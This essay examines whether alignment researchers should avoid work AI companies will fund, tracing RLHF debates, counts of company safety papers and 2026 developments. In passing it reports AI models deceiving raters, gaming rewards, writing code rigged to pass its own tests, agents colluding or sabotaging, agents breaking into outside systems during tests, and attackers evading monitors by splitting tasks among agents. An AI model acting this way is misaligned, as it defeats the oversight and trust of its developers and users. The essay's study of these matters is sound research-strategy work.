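# Whether alignment researchers should avoid work that AI companies will fund anyway

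## The rule and the dispute that produced it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check easily. Some of it also improves AI products, and companies that sell AI have a reason to pay for that part. In 2022 and 2023, some people who worried about the risks of AI argued that alignment researchers should leave such work to the companies and work on problems that nobody profits from solving. The argument developed around one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety-minded researchers helped create RLHF, which became a standard way to turn a language model into a usable chatbot.

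### How RLHF works

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions about gardening. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text from the internet. When a user asks why their tomato leaves are turning yellow, the model may give a good answer, or it may continue the text like a web forum thread, with a second gardener complaining about the same problem.

The company first collects comparisons. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an interface from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, in which a paid rater chats with the model and picks the better of two replies. The rater might prefer a reply that mentions overwatering and lack of nitrogen to a vague one about plants needing care.

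Next the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives every reply a score r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is about 95%.

Finally, the chatbot goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. In the ideal case, according to the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability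 multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score. If β is 1 and one reply scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about seven. Ideally, then, RLHF changes only how often the model gives replies that it could already have given. The main alternative in the dispute, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good example answers, without using scores.

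The score stands in for raters' approval, which stands in for what people want. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted. He added that developers cannot run RLHF for very long before the model learns to game the score. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, described two deeper problems. First, raters may be unable to tell whether an action is good, or may be wrong about it, in which case their feedback selects for models that deceive them. Second, even perfect feedback would not catch a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to seize power.

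In the comments on Shlegeris's post, Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, gave a toy model of how training a chatbot for approval can make it less truthful. The chatbot draws on three internal parts. The first produces output that is both true and persuasive, the second output that is only true, and the third output that is only persuasive. The weights on the parts add up to 1. Because raters can measure only persuasiveness, training moves all the weight to whichever part is most persuasive on average. If that is the third, the average truth score drops to zero. Marks doubted that the example had much to do with the failures people see in practice, so it is better taken as an illustration of the worry than as evidence for it.

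### Neglectedness, counterfactual impact and displacement

Whether a researcher should work on RLHF depends both on whether RLHF is useful and on what other people will do. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem gets, or will get, from others. The more neglected a problem is, the more one extra person usually adds. A problem with three people on it today is not neglected in this sense if a large company will put a hundred on it next year, unless those three can do something useful before the hundred arrive.

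Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you do a piece of work and what would have happened without you. If a researcher publishes a result a week before a company would have, their counterfactual impact is that the result arrives about a week earlier, however good the paper is.

Displacement occurs when outside work replaces work that a company would otherwise have paid for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company plans to spend ten researcher-years on making its chatbot follow instructions, and a charity then funds two more. If the company cuts its own effort to eight and a half in response, the total rises by half a researcher-year, and three quarters of the charity's contribution has in effect gone to the company. The company may put the one and a half researcher-years it saved into something else, and what it chooses matters a good deal.

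### The rule as a commenter put it in 2022

Earlier in 2022 Marks had posted a short defence of RLHF on the forum LessWrong, in reply to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had called the technique actively harmful. Marks took Wentworth's argument to be that RLHF teaches systems only to look good to their reviewers, so researchers who rely on it may believe they have solved alignment when the problem is only hidden. Marks replied that whether systems learn to deceive their reviewers is an empirical question, and that RLHF might be one part of a solution.

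A commenter on the thread then asked what would have happened if the RLHF researchers had worked on another project. Marks found this question about counterfactual impact tricky, so he instead explained how RLHF might help with alignment and what people had learned from it so far. For example, a simulated agent had learned to do a backflip from only 900 bits of human feedback, where each bit is a single either-or judgment.

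The commenter replied that companies will of course use human feedback, because they want their systems to do what they intend, but that people worry about AI risk in the first place because they expect this not to be enough. Capabilities researchers, whose work makes AI more able or more useful, have to figure out RLHF anyway to build their products. The commenter's rule was that safety researchers should therefore anticipate where RLHF will fall short and work on that. A later comment in the same thread put the companies' motive for using human feedback more bluntly, saying they will do it "since their products will embarrass them otherwise".

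The commenter did not claim to believe the rule, writing "I don't actually think this" because they had not thought about the matter much and were mostly deferring to others. So the rule began as a position someone was trying out, and its later popularity does not mean that anyone had worked it through at the start.

Marks accepted the rule "as a general heuristic", though he warned that he was new to the subject and that his opinion about such heuristics probably wasn't worth much. He had two reservations. First, RLHF research might be valuable enough for alignment to make up for being less neglected. Second, companies might never try some versions of the work. His example was Redwood Research's attempt to get a model to describe a person being injured in only about one in 10^30 text completions, which is far more reliable than a company needs to avoid embarrassment. (Redwood had by then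 reported on the project, and Marks noted that it seemed to have filtered the model's outputs with a classifier instead of using RLHF.) The second reservation implies that neglectedness has to be judged project by project, since a company may fund some RLHF projects and have no use for others.

The rule also depends on the problems companies leave unsolved being different in kind from the ones they fix. If they were the same problems at a larger scale, commercial work would gradually reduce them. The commenter thought they were different, but was very uncertain. If a present-day chatbot misleads customers about a product, its developers can train it to stop, and it will probably just become more honest. A system that understood its own situation and had its own goals might respond to the same training by learning to conceal its intentions. Another participant doubted that the distinction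 was so sharp. Animals far less clever than people hide and lie in wait, and a chatbot trying to make a sale already has something to gain by leaving out the product's defects. If early systems show early forms of the dangerous behaviour, companies will encounter some of it themselves, and what they learn about ordinary failures will help alignment more than the rule implies.

### Wasted work and harmful work

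The commenter made two arguments when restating the worry later in the thread. The first was that companies will do RLHF by default, so safety researchers' work on it is wasted. The second was that by doing it now, safety researchers help those companies get products to market sooner and free up their time for other capabilities research. On this second argument the work does harm, because it could make AI more profitable and so bring dangerous systems sooner.

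People often confuse the objection that such work is wasted with the objection that it is harmful, though the two call for different behaviour. A researcher whose work is merely wasted should switch to something better if it exists, and loses little by carrying on if it doesn't. If the work is harmful, the researcher should stop even with nothing else to do, or at least stop publicising the results.

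The charges of waste and acceleration also rest on conflicting assumptions. The charge of waste is strongest if companies would have had the technique just as soon without the outside researchers, but in that case the researchers can't have sped up AI by bringing it forward. To the extent that they did make it arrive sooner, the effect includes any benefit of having the technique sooner as well as the acceleration. One critic of RLHF argued in early 2023 that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it advanced capabilities. The second half of this argument leaves out the work's benefit, which is the point in dispute.

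Both charges can be fully true only if outside work displaces the company's own. Suppose RLHF arrives on the same day it would have anyway, but outsiders do half the work, and the company moves the engineers it no longer needs to making its models more powerful. Then capabilities research gains some engineers and alignment gains nothing. The commenter's remark about freeing up the companies' time amounts to this argument. How much this matters depends on whether companies reassign people in this way, and nobody in the thread offered evidence either way.

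In December 2022, Shlegeris answered the two questions separately. He thought the first papers applying RLHF to deep learning had produced some value. He was unsure whether RLHF work had done massive net harm by making AI easier to sell, but he found it quite plausible that it had sped up AI development by a notable amount, and thought this was probably bad. He was more confident that a boycott by safety researchers would not have kept superficially well-behaved models off the market, since making one takes only a little RLHF.

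### Why the speed of AI progress matters

How much work companies will do by default depends on how AI develops. In another 2022 post, Shlegeris compared fast and slow takeoffs. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from modest importance to overwhelming power so quickly that the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now. People already worried about it should expect to do most of the alignment research themselves, and, as in an ordinary research field, their task is to solve a technical problem. In a slow takeoff, AI systems already matter a great deal when they are powerful but not yet dangerous. Many alignment problems appear in these systems first, and industry works on them because they make its products worse.

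In the slow case, Shlegeris argued, people worried about catastrophe are in effect collaborating with a much larger number of future AI researchers, who will be less cautious in some ways and will plan ahead less. It is therefore useful to work out now which parts of the problem those researchers will not take care of. Choosing a research project becomes partly a sociological question about what will be obvious to whom and when. He applied this to several well-known proposals, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He had once thought that only people preoccupied with alignment would come up with these ideas. By 2022 he expected everyone to use the simple versions, because a developer with a capable AI system will naturally use it to help check the next one. On this view, the proposals' contribution was an analysis of how far such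 methods could go, and he did not think it obvious that developers would push them that far.

The Global Priorities Project, a research group concerned with how to choose between causes, had used the same premise to compare the two scenarios. If a slow takeoff leaves time for much more safety work, an extra piece of work matters more in a fast one, where less will be done in total. The group concluded that safety researchers should generally direct today's work at fast takeoffs, even if they would prefer a slow one. Shlegeris's advice is for people who expect the slow scenario and want to know what is left to do in it. Under both arguments, the rule is weaker the faster one expects AI to advance, because a company can't be relied on to fix problems it has no time to notice.

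The replies to Shlegeris challenged the idea that industry's effort would be useful. One commenter argued that companies will keep adjusting a system until customers stop seeing problems, even if problems remain, and that RLHF is the kind of method that produces this result. Shlegeris answered that the public does notice when a widely used system is slightly off, as it had with Facebook's news feed. The commenter replied that Facebook then changes the feed, leaving only the problems nobody noticed. Another reply imagined a self-driving car with 1,001 patches, each fixing one fault in that car and none helping to align a more general system. If these objections are right, gradual progress brings a lot of commercial spending on alignment that achieves little. The objections don't refute the rule, since outsiders can still work on the problems customers don't see, but they imply that outsiders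 shouldn't dismiss a problem just because a company has a team assigned to it.

### The rule in 2023

By 2023 the same reasoning was appearing in other debates. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that a company wanting to win the race to build highly capable AI would have to solve alignment. One commenter agreed with many of the particulars but disliked the message. The commenter thought commercial pressure would prevent most repeats of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour had embarrassed the company that February. But it would not lead companies to fund research on systems that deceive their developers, because it rewards the appearance of doing what users want. The commenter wanted extra attention to go to research with no direct commercial benefit, which was likely to be the most neglected.

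A reply pointed out that the original post had relied on more than the profit motive. The post also described pressure from society's limits on what companies may release, with experts raising the alarm and governments acting on it. Applying the rule therefore means considering regulation as well as profit. Companies may do unprofitable safety work because a regulator requires it, so a researcher who looks only at what sells would overestimate how neglected some problems are. The reply also conceded that good regulation of how companies release AI is hard to achieve, and that regulating how they develop it is much harder.

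Around the same time, a reader used the rule to question OpenAI's plans. The company's alignment team intended to build AI systems that would do alignment research. It had answered the objection that this would also help automate capabilities research by saying that such automation would happen anyway. The reader asked why, in that case, a safety team was spending substantial resources on it. The team could wait for other machine-learning researchers to do the job, the reader argued, and meanwhile work on something specific to safety, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. And if those researchers would not do it well enough, then the safety team was advancing capabilities after all. This argument resembles the dilemma about RLHF and has a similar gap. Other researchers might automate coding and experiments well but put little effort into checking whether an AI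 system's alignment research is any good, which would leave the safety team a part of the job that nobody else was going to do.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, answered the technique's critics in January 2023.

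## Judging whether companies would do the work anyway

Christiano's answer was that safety work done early has value even if companies would have done it later. To apply either that answer or the rule it was meant to rebut, a researcher has to predict what companies will do. In the 2022 threads, people mostly based these predictions on a general sense of what would embarrass a company. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is more systematic. It considers three incentives that a company might have to do safety research, and applies them to eleven kinds of research.

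### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

A company has a reputational reason to do the work if doing so would attract customers or skilled staff, or make a public disaster less likely. It also has a reason if the work would make its AI more useful or help it comply with the law, including laws it expects soon.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of a company's staff and leaders out of their assessment. Concern about large-scale risks had helped motivate the founders of all three companies they studied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). But they thought it was unclear how that concern would affect which research topics the companies chose, and they thought profit might matter more as the sums involved grew.

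Companies have all of these reasons to fund RLHF. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, which protects the company's reputation, and less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may prohibit. Above all, it makes the chatbot respond to what the user asked. Anyone who went through this list in 2024 would have concluded that companies would pay for RLHF. This would have been harder to predict in 2017, at the time of the backflip experiment, because there was no obvious product for the technique to improve. The relevant incentives are those a company will have over the life of the project, which can be very different from today's.

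Debate between AI systems is a slower and more speculative approach than RLHF. Delaney and colleagues put both in the same category, "enhancing human feedback", but found that companies had much less reason to pursue debate. It was too undeveloped to improve any system already on sale, and they thought corporate decision-makers would prefer work that produced benefits sooner. Companies publish a lot on human feedback, but most of that effort goes to RLHF and similar methods, so a funder would be mistaken to turn down a debate project because of it.

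In 2024 companies had little reason to do research on power-seeking, the tendency AI systems might have to gather money or other resources because these help with almost any goal. Most of the danger lay in future systems, so the work would do little for a company's reputation. Much power-seeking is legal, which makes it hard to regulate directly, although liability for a serious accident might give companies some reason to prevent it. The work could also make products worse. For example, a system that manages a supply chain has to make complicated plans and pursue them persistently, and training it to avoid acquiring power might make it worse at the job.

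### What the companies published from 2022 to 2024

To see what companies were already doing, Delaney and colleagues counted papers published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the three companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and sorted each into a single category after reading its title and abstract. They then used the incentives to predict how company effort would change over the next few years.

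| Kind of research | Papers | Predicted company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 (39%) | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) | 19 (24%) | No large fall |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Some increase |
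| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Some increase |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 (3%) | Little change |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 1 (1%) | Little change |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Little change |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Some increase |

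The count leaves out research the companies didn't publish. A company may withhold safety research because publishing it would help competitors improve their products, or because nobody wants to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues thought withholding was especially likely for robustness research, since publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. A fault in their code also caused their first version to exclude some relevant papers, and they finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024. One sentence in the corrected version still puts Anthropic's share at 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the corrected total is 19, so that sentence is probably left over from the first version.

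Even the corrected data had gaps. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post sharing the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the dataset missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three missing papers and two blog posts that he considered comparable to Anthropic updates in the dataset. He added two more papers that would qualify under a broad definition, which he thought fair because the human feedback category included almost any paper about "aligning" a model after its initial training. A co-author of the study replied that neither search had found the papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently.

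Adding all seven of Conmy's items and changing nothing else would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30%. It would still rank second, so the broad pattern holds, but a difference of a few percentage points between categories means little. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that paper counts don't measure quality.

### The forecast two years later

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies. By late 2026, their prediction had proved most clearly wrong for multi-agent safety.

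They were pessimistic there mainly because, when several AI systems cause harm together, it may be hard to tell whose system was to blame. That makes harm to any one company's reputation less of a threat and effective regulation less likely. They did note that companies would want their agents to work well together, and that DeepMind had already done related work that their search had missed.

In 2026 Anthropic published several pieces of research on groups of AI agents. In one, it simulated a consultancy and a software team staffed by agents, and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. In August, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents.

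In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's earlier version had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Each of the 1,000 agents worked in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions separately. It is hard to say how much of this is safety research, since the experiment is also advertising for the model. But a company that wants customers to run thousands of agents needs some way to contain them, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to do work that, according to the forecast, companies would neglect.

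Other incentives had grown too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers got past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing harmful tasks among agents. In August, the Australian Government (2026) published a report on the risks of multi-agent systems and how to control them, which could be an early step towards regulation.

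The original argument about blame may still hold for agents built by different companies. Anthropic's experiments mostly concern agents that it built itself or that work for a single organisation, where responsibility is fairly clear. An outside body, the Cooperative AI Foundation, led an early attempt to map the wider problem. Its *New Report*, written with academic and industry researchers, classifies the ways that interacting systems can fail, including conflict between systems with different goals and collusion in markets. A researcher who wants to avoid duplicating company work would probably do better to study interactions between different companies' agents than teams of agents from one developer.

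Delaney and colleagues thought most companies would be nervous about creating model organisms, because deliberately building a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. If a company's products later caused harm, a court might also treat the research as evidence that the company had known of the danger. But they thought Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the method, might continue with it anyway.

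Anthropic did continue, and it has used the results in its safety arguments. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 cites the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models as one reason to think the released model is safe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* similarly draws on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post had anticipated this kind of use, arguing that if flawed models turn out to be hard to make, that is evidence that alignment is easier than feared, and so a reason for less regulation. A company that has to defend its models in public may therefore want such research. But Anthropic was the named exception, so its reports are weak evidence about the other two companies.

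The forecast for safety by design looks sound so far. The companies' main products still come from deep learning, the method that safety by design is meant to replace. The think tank CFG judged that industry was unlikely to prioritise a science of safe AI and had shown few signs of doing so, but CFG was arguing for government investment, which gave it a reason to stress the gap.

Even so, a subject that companies ignore may have other funders. A British government agency had committed £59 million to AI with formal safety guarantees by 2024. A subject may also have few researchers because it looks unpromising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was long a leading supporter of mathematical work on the nature of agency, but moved away from it after losing confidence that it would produce results in time. Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each approach was, and warned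 that their study could not identify good funding opportunities by itself for that reason.

### Problems that appear after release

Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on developing safe systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also covers research on systems already in use. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they gave each institution a proportional share.

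They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words associated with risks in real use, such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "addictive". By this measure, 4% of the companies' papers dealt with such risks, compared with 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted nine company papers on medicine and eight on misinformation, compared with 53 university papers on each. They found no papers on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them.

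The gap between 4% and 6% is small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but the breakdown by topic is more informative. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, and the universities published 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. As a share of their output, the companies therefore published about twice as much as the universities on these faults, and fixing them directly improves the product. By the same measure, they published less than half as much on medicine. This is roughly what we would expect from the usefulness incentive.

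Companies may study the other risks in private, where they have far better data than outsiders. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good reason not to publish, because they fear lawsuits and helping competitors. They also blame a research culture preoccupied with existential risk, in which researchers look for danger in the model itself and neglect how people use it. If they are right, some real-world harms get little attention from either companies or the alignment researchers trying to avoid work that companies would do anyway.

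### Whether interpretability is commercially driven

Interpretability was the second-largest category in the 2024 count, and safety researchers disagree about why companies fund it. Critics compare it to the American space programme, which attracted huge budgets partly because Moon rockets and missiles use similar technology. They think companies like interpretability because understanding a model's inner workings will help them find inefficiencies and build better models. They cite Hyena, a more efficient language model design whose developers used tests taken from interpretability research.

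Sceptics of this account reply that nobody has yet used interpretability to make a major capabilities advance that would not have happened otherwise, and that a paper announcing a new technique is poor evidence that the technique works. They think the field is popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most alignment research lacks. The critics answer that the influence may be indirect. Chris Olah's interpretability work, for instance, shaped how many researchers think about neural networks. But a profit-seeking company has the least reason to pay for indirect benefits that spread across a whole field.

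Companies may also fund interpretability because it helps them hire. It teaches skills that carry over to ordinary machine-learning jobs, so it attracts young researchers, and companies know how to judge the results. Delaney and colleagues expected good interpretability work to help companies recruit staff more than attract customers. They thought regulation requiring AI decisions to be explainable might add an incentive, but they also suggested the large number of interpretability papers might reflect Anthropic's particular history and values.

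Companies may fund interpretability even if it isn't profitable, so both its funding and its profitability matter in applying the rule. If Anthropic funds it mainly from conviction, that funding still makes the field less neglected, but the danger of speeding up AI is smaller than the critics fear. Funding that depends on a few leaders' convictions is also easier to cut than funding for something customers pay for, so an outside researcher should be less confident that it will last.

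### Safe products or fast releases

People who apply the rule often assume that companies will at least make their current models safe. On this view, testing and monitoring today's chatbots is ordinary product work that charities should not pay for. Others disagree because they think a company's strongest incentive is to release the next big model as soon as possible.

Companies have plausible commercial reasons both to do alignment work and to neglect it. Businesses will not want an AI agent that leaks personal data or writes code rigged to pass its own tests, so there is a large market for fixing these faults. But a breakthrough in performance or cost is usually worth more to a company than one in alignment, and safety research may be among the first things cut when money runs short.

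Anthropic's launch at the start of September 2026 fits both accounts, because the company was selling safety while racing competitors. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company introduced all three in one update, and quoted an investor who was impressed that it had released its model before OpenAI's. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) explained that Anthropic also offered business customers a system that monitors for misuse without retaining their data.

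Companies seem to have the least incentive to fix current models where faults are hard to see. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models still misbehave mainly because their training rewards the wrong things on tasks whose results are hard to check, and the usual remedies don't solve this in practice. Customers will have trouble noticing the same faults. But companies may also be unable to fix these faults at present, so a fault's persistence doesn't prove that nobody is paying to remove it.

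### How the 2026 incidents changed incentives

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing some of its AI training for two weeks.

Anthropic, which had reported break-ins by its own models that summer, paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at the time, and Fortune described the pauses as a shift for an industry that had spent years racing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed its incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in earlier reports on its models, but knowing about them had not led to the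 changes it made after the incidents.

Some of those changes took a lot of effort. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was lending 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It was moving staff off its products, the reverse of what the LessWrong commenter had feared in 2022. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

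These figures show that effort rose, but they don't measure safety budgets. The engineers were on loan and may return to their old teams. Much of their work was on security, which can contain a badly behaved model without improving its behavior. The evidence also covers only the first weeks after the incidents.

Still, Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would take more interest in power-seeking once their systems began to show it, and the incentives had since moved in that direction. Breaking into a computer system to complete a task is at least closely related to power-seeking. Anyone who chose the subject in 2024 because companies were ignoring it would need to check again after the summer of 2026. Companies were also still under pressure to release models. Anthropic set out its changes on 31 August and had released its new models by the next day.

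## Working out what an early start is worth

A company may take years to start a piece of safety work that it will eventually do. A researcher who does the work now brings it forward, and anyone applying the rule has to decide what the extra time is worth. People have argued about this in most detail for RLHF, which Christiano worked on at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021.

### Christiano's case for going first

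Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and in October 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He defended doing it earlier, so that people could start on whatever came next, and doing it in a cleaner form. Developers who needed a quick fix might otherwise have settled on improvised methods that gave them no reward function to adjust. He thought that if companies never adopted RLHF, it would probably be because such methods worked just as well.

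Part of Christiano's case was about the order in which a field solves its problems. He had long expected RLHF to run into both of the deeper problems Shlegeris described, raters' mistakes and models that behave well only until they can do harm. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so the deeper problems didn't interest them. It is hard to recruit people to fix a flaw in a method nobody has built, especially when existing models fail in much plainer ways. Building the method also helps show which worries are real. Christiano thought a lot of earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed a prohibitive amount of human feedback, and the backflip experiment gave some evidence that it didn't.

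Later methods also reuse parts of RLHF. Debate and recursive reward modelling (where AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge the next system) still require developers to teach a model to predict the verdicts of a slow and expensive judge. Researchers who do this work also learn how to turn ideas into running systems. Christiano worried that if alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether, they wouldn't know how to implement a good idea when they finally had one.

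In the 2022 thread where a commenter had tried out the rule, Christiano wrote that some of these benefits had already arrived. He thought that companies were adopting RLHF sooner than they otherwise would have, and that many of their staff now understood the remaining alignment problems better, which made them more likely to work on those problems productively or to recognise a solution from elsewhere. Christiano was a well-placed insider, but he was judging his own work and offered no comparison to support his impression. Another participant made a similar point about outsiders. When a Chinese research consortium tries RLHF and finds that it only partly works, it will want to know why, and an existing literature on the subject would help.

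Critics feared that companies' staff would instead learn less, because RLHF would let companies train away the visible faults and leave the underlying ones. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a deliberately weak judge and check its outputs with a stronger one. He added that without RLHF, companies would have hidden most of the same faults with cruder fixes. His reply works for researchers who look for the faults, but a company has less reason to look for them when its product behaves well.

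### The neutral-or-harmful dilemma

A critic replied to Christiano's 2023 post that RLHF work was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He said that, by the same reasoning, scaling up language models would have had no effect on the arrival of advanced AI, because somebody would have done it for other purposes. He thought the main effect of most science and engineering was to make things happen sooner. He also said that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits.

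This is a good answer to the dilemma as the critic stated it, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. An early start is worthwhile only if the benefits begin sooner than the harms or are larger.

Christiano argued that OpenAI's researchers started on RLHF sooner than companies would have, before it mattered much commercially. As RLHF became more important to products, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. Researchers could therefore use it while there was little money in it, and companies would have had it anyway by the time there was. This argument holds only if companies on their own would have been ready at about the time RLHF became valuable, and if researchers could build on it before then. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that companies would have been ready, and Christiano himself came to doubt that researchers could build on it so early.

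Christiano also argued that the harm was probably small, because safety researchers were a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up. The critic objected that progress on capabilities is easier than progress on alignment. Christiano replied that this also raises the output of capabilities researchers, who are much more numerous, so safety researchers' share of capabilities progress stays the same. This arithmetic is right for the average project, but he accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn it. Habryka thought RLHF looked like such a case.

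### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Habryka thought the launch had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he took to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the company's earlier language model. He also did not think RLHF was inevitable, because GPT-3 had been out for a long time and the only other leading lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

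Christiano thought ChatGPT could have been nearly as successful if OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues instead of RLHF. ChatGPT was easy to access and designed for conversation with ordinary users, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers. The public hadn't noticed how far language models had come, and he expected them to find out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He also believed that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka would have been more persuaded by the example of an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano.

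Each man's view of RLHF's importance makes his view of its inevitability harder to defend. If RLHF was what made ChatGPT sell, companies had a strong reason to develop it and probably would have done so before long. If supervised fine-tuning was nearly as good, RLHF did little to speed up AI, but companies also had less reason to bother with it. Habryka could reply that nobody had spotted the opportunity. He recalled Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to be a big commercial obstacle because otherwise more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it (though he warned he might be misremembering). Christiano could reply that companies would still have valued having the cleaner method. For other techniques too, high commercial value makes each year of early arrival more harmful, but it probably also means that alignment researchers' work brings the technique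 forward by fewer years.

### Estimates of the acceleration

When Christiano questioned the $10 billion figure, Habryka derived it again from rough guesses. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He supposed that investment varies by about 50% depending on the year, and that half of this variation depends on which products take off. That half comes to $50–125 billion, so ChatGPT would have to explain 8–20% of it to account for $10 billion.

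Another commenter thought the total was much too high. Spending $50 billion at one company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, at firms that employed 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend more like $50 billion between them. With that total, Habryka's method attributes $1–2.5 billion to ChatGPT instead of $10 billion. But this is still 2–5% of all the investment, and the share matters more than the dollar figure for how much AI development speeds up.

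Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he accepted the 2–5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had shortened timelines by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at highly capable AI than most investment was, which might multiply its effect by three to five, and he saw some chance that the launch had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

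Both ranges are for the launch, not for RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of the launch's effect to RLHF, which implies 4 to 8 weeks or more. Christiano later guessed at the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He thought it put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. (Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.) This is compatible with the launch having an effect of several weeks, since many people built the product. All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano called his own "wild". He also thought critics had picked the wrong target, and that the better case for safety researchers having done harm was that they had helped to train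 language models at all.

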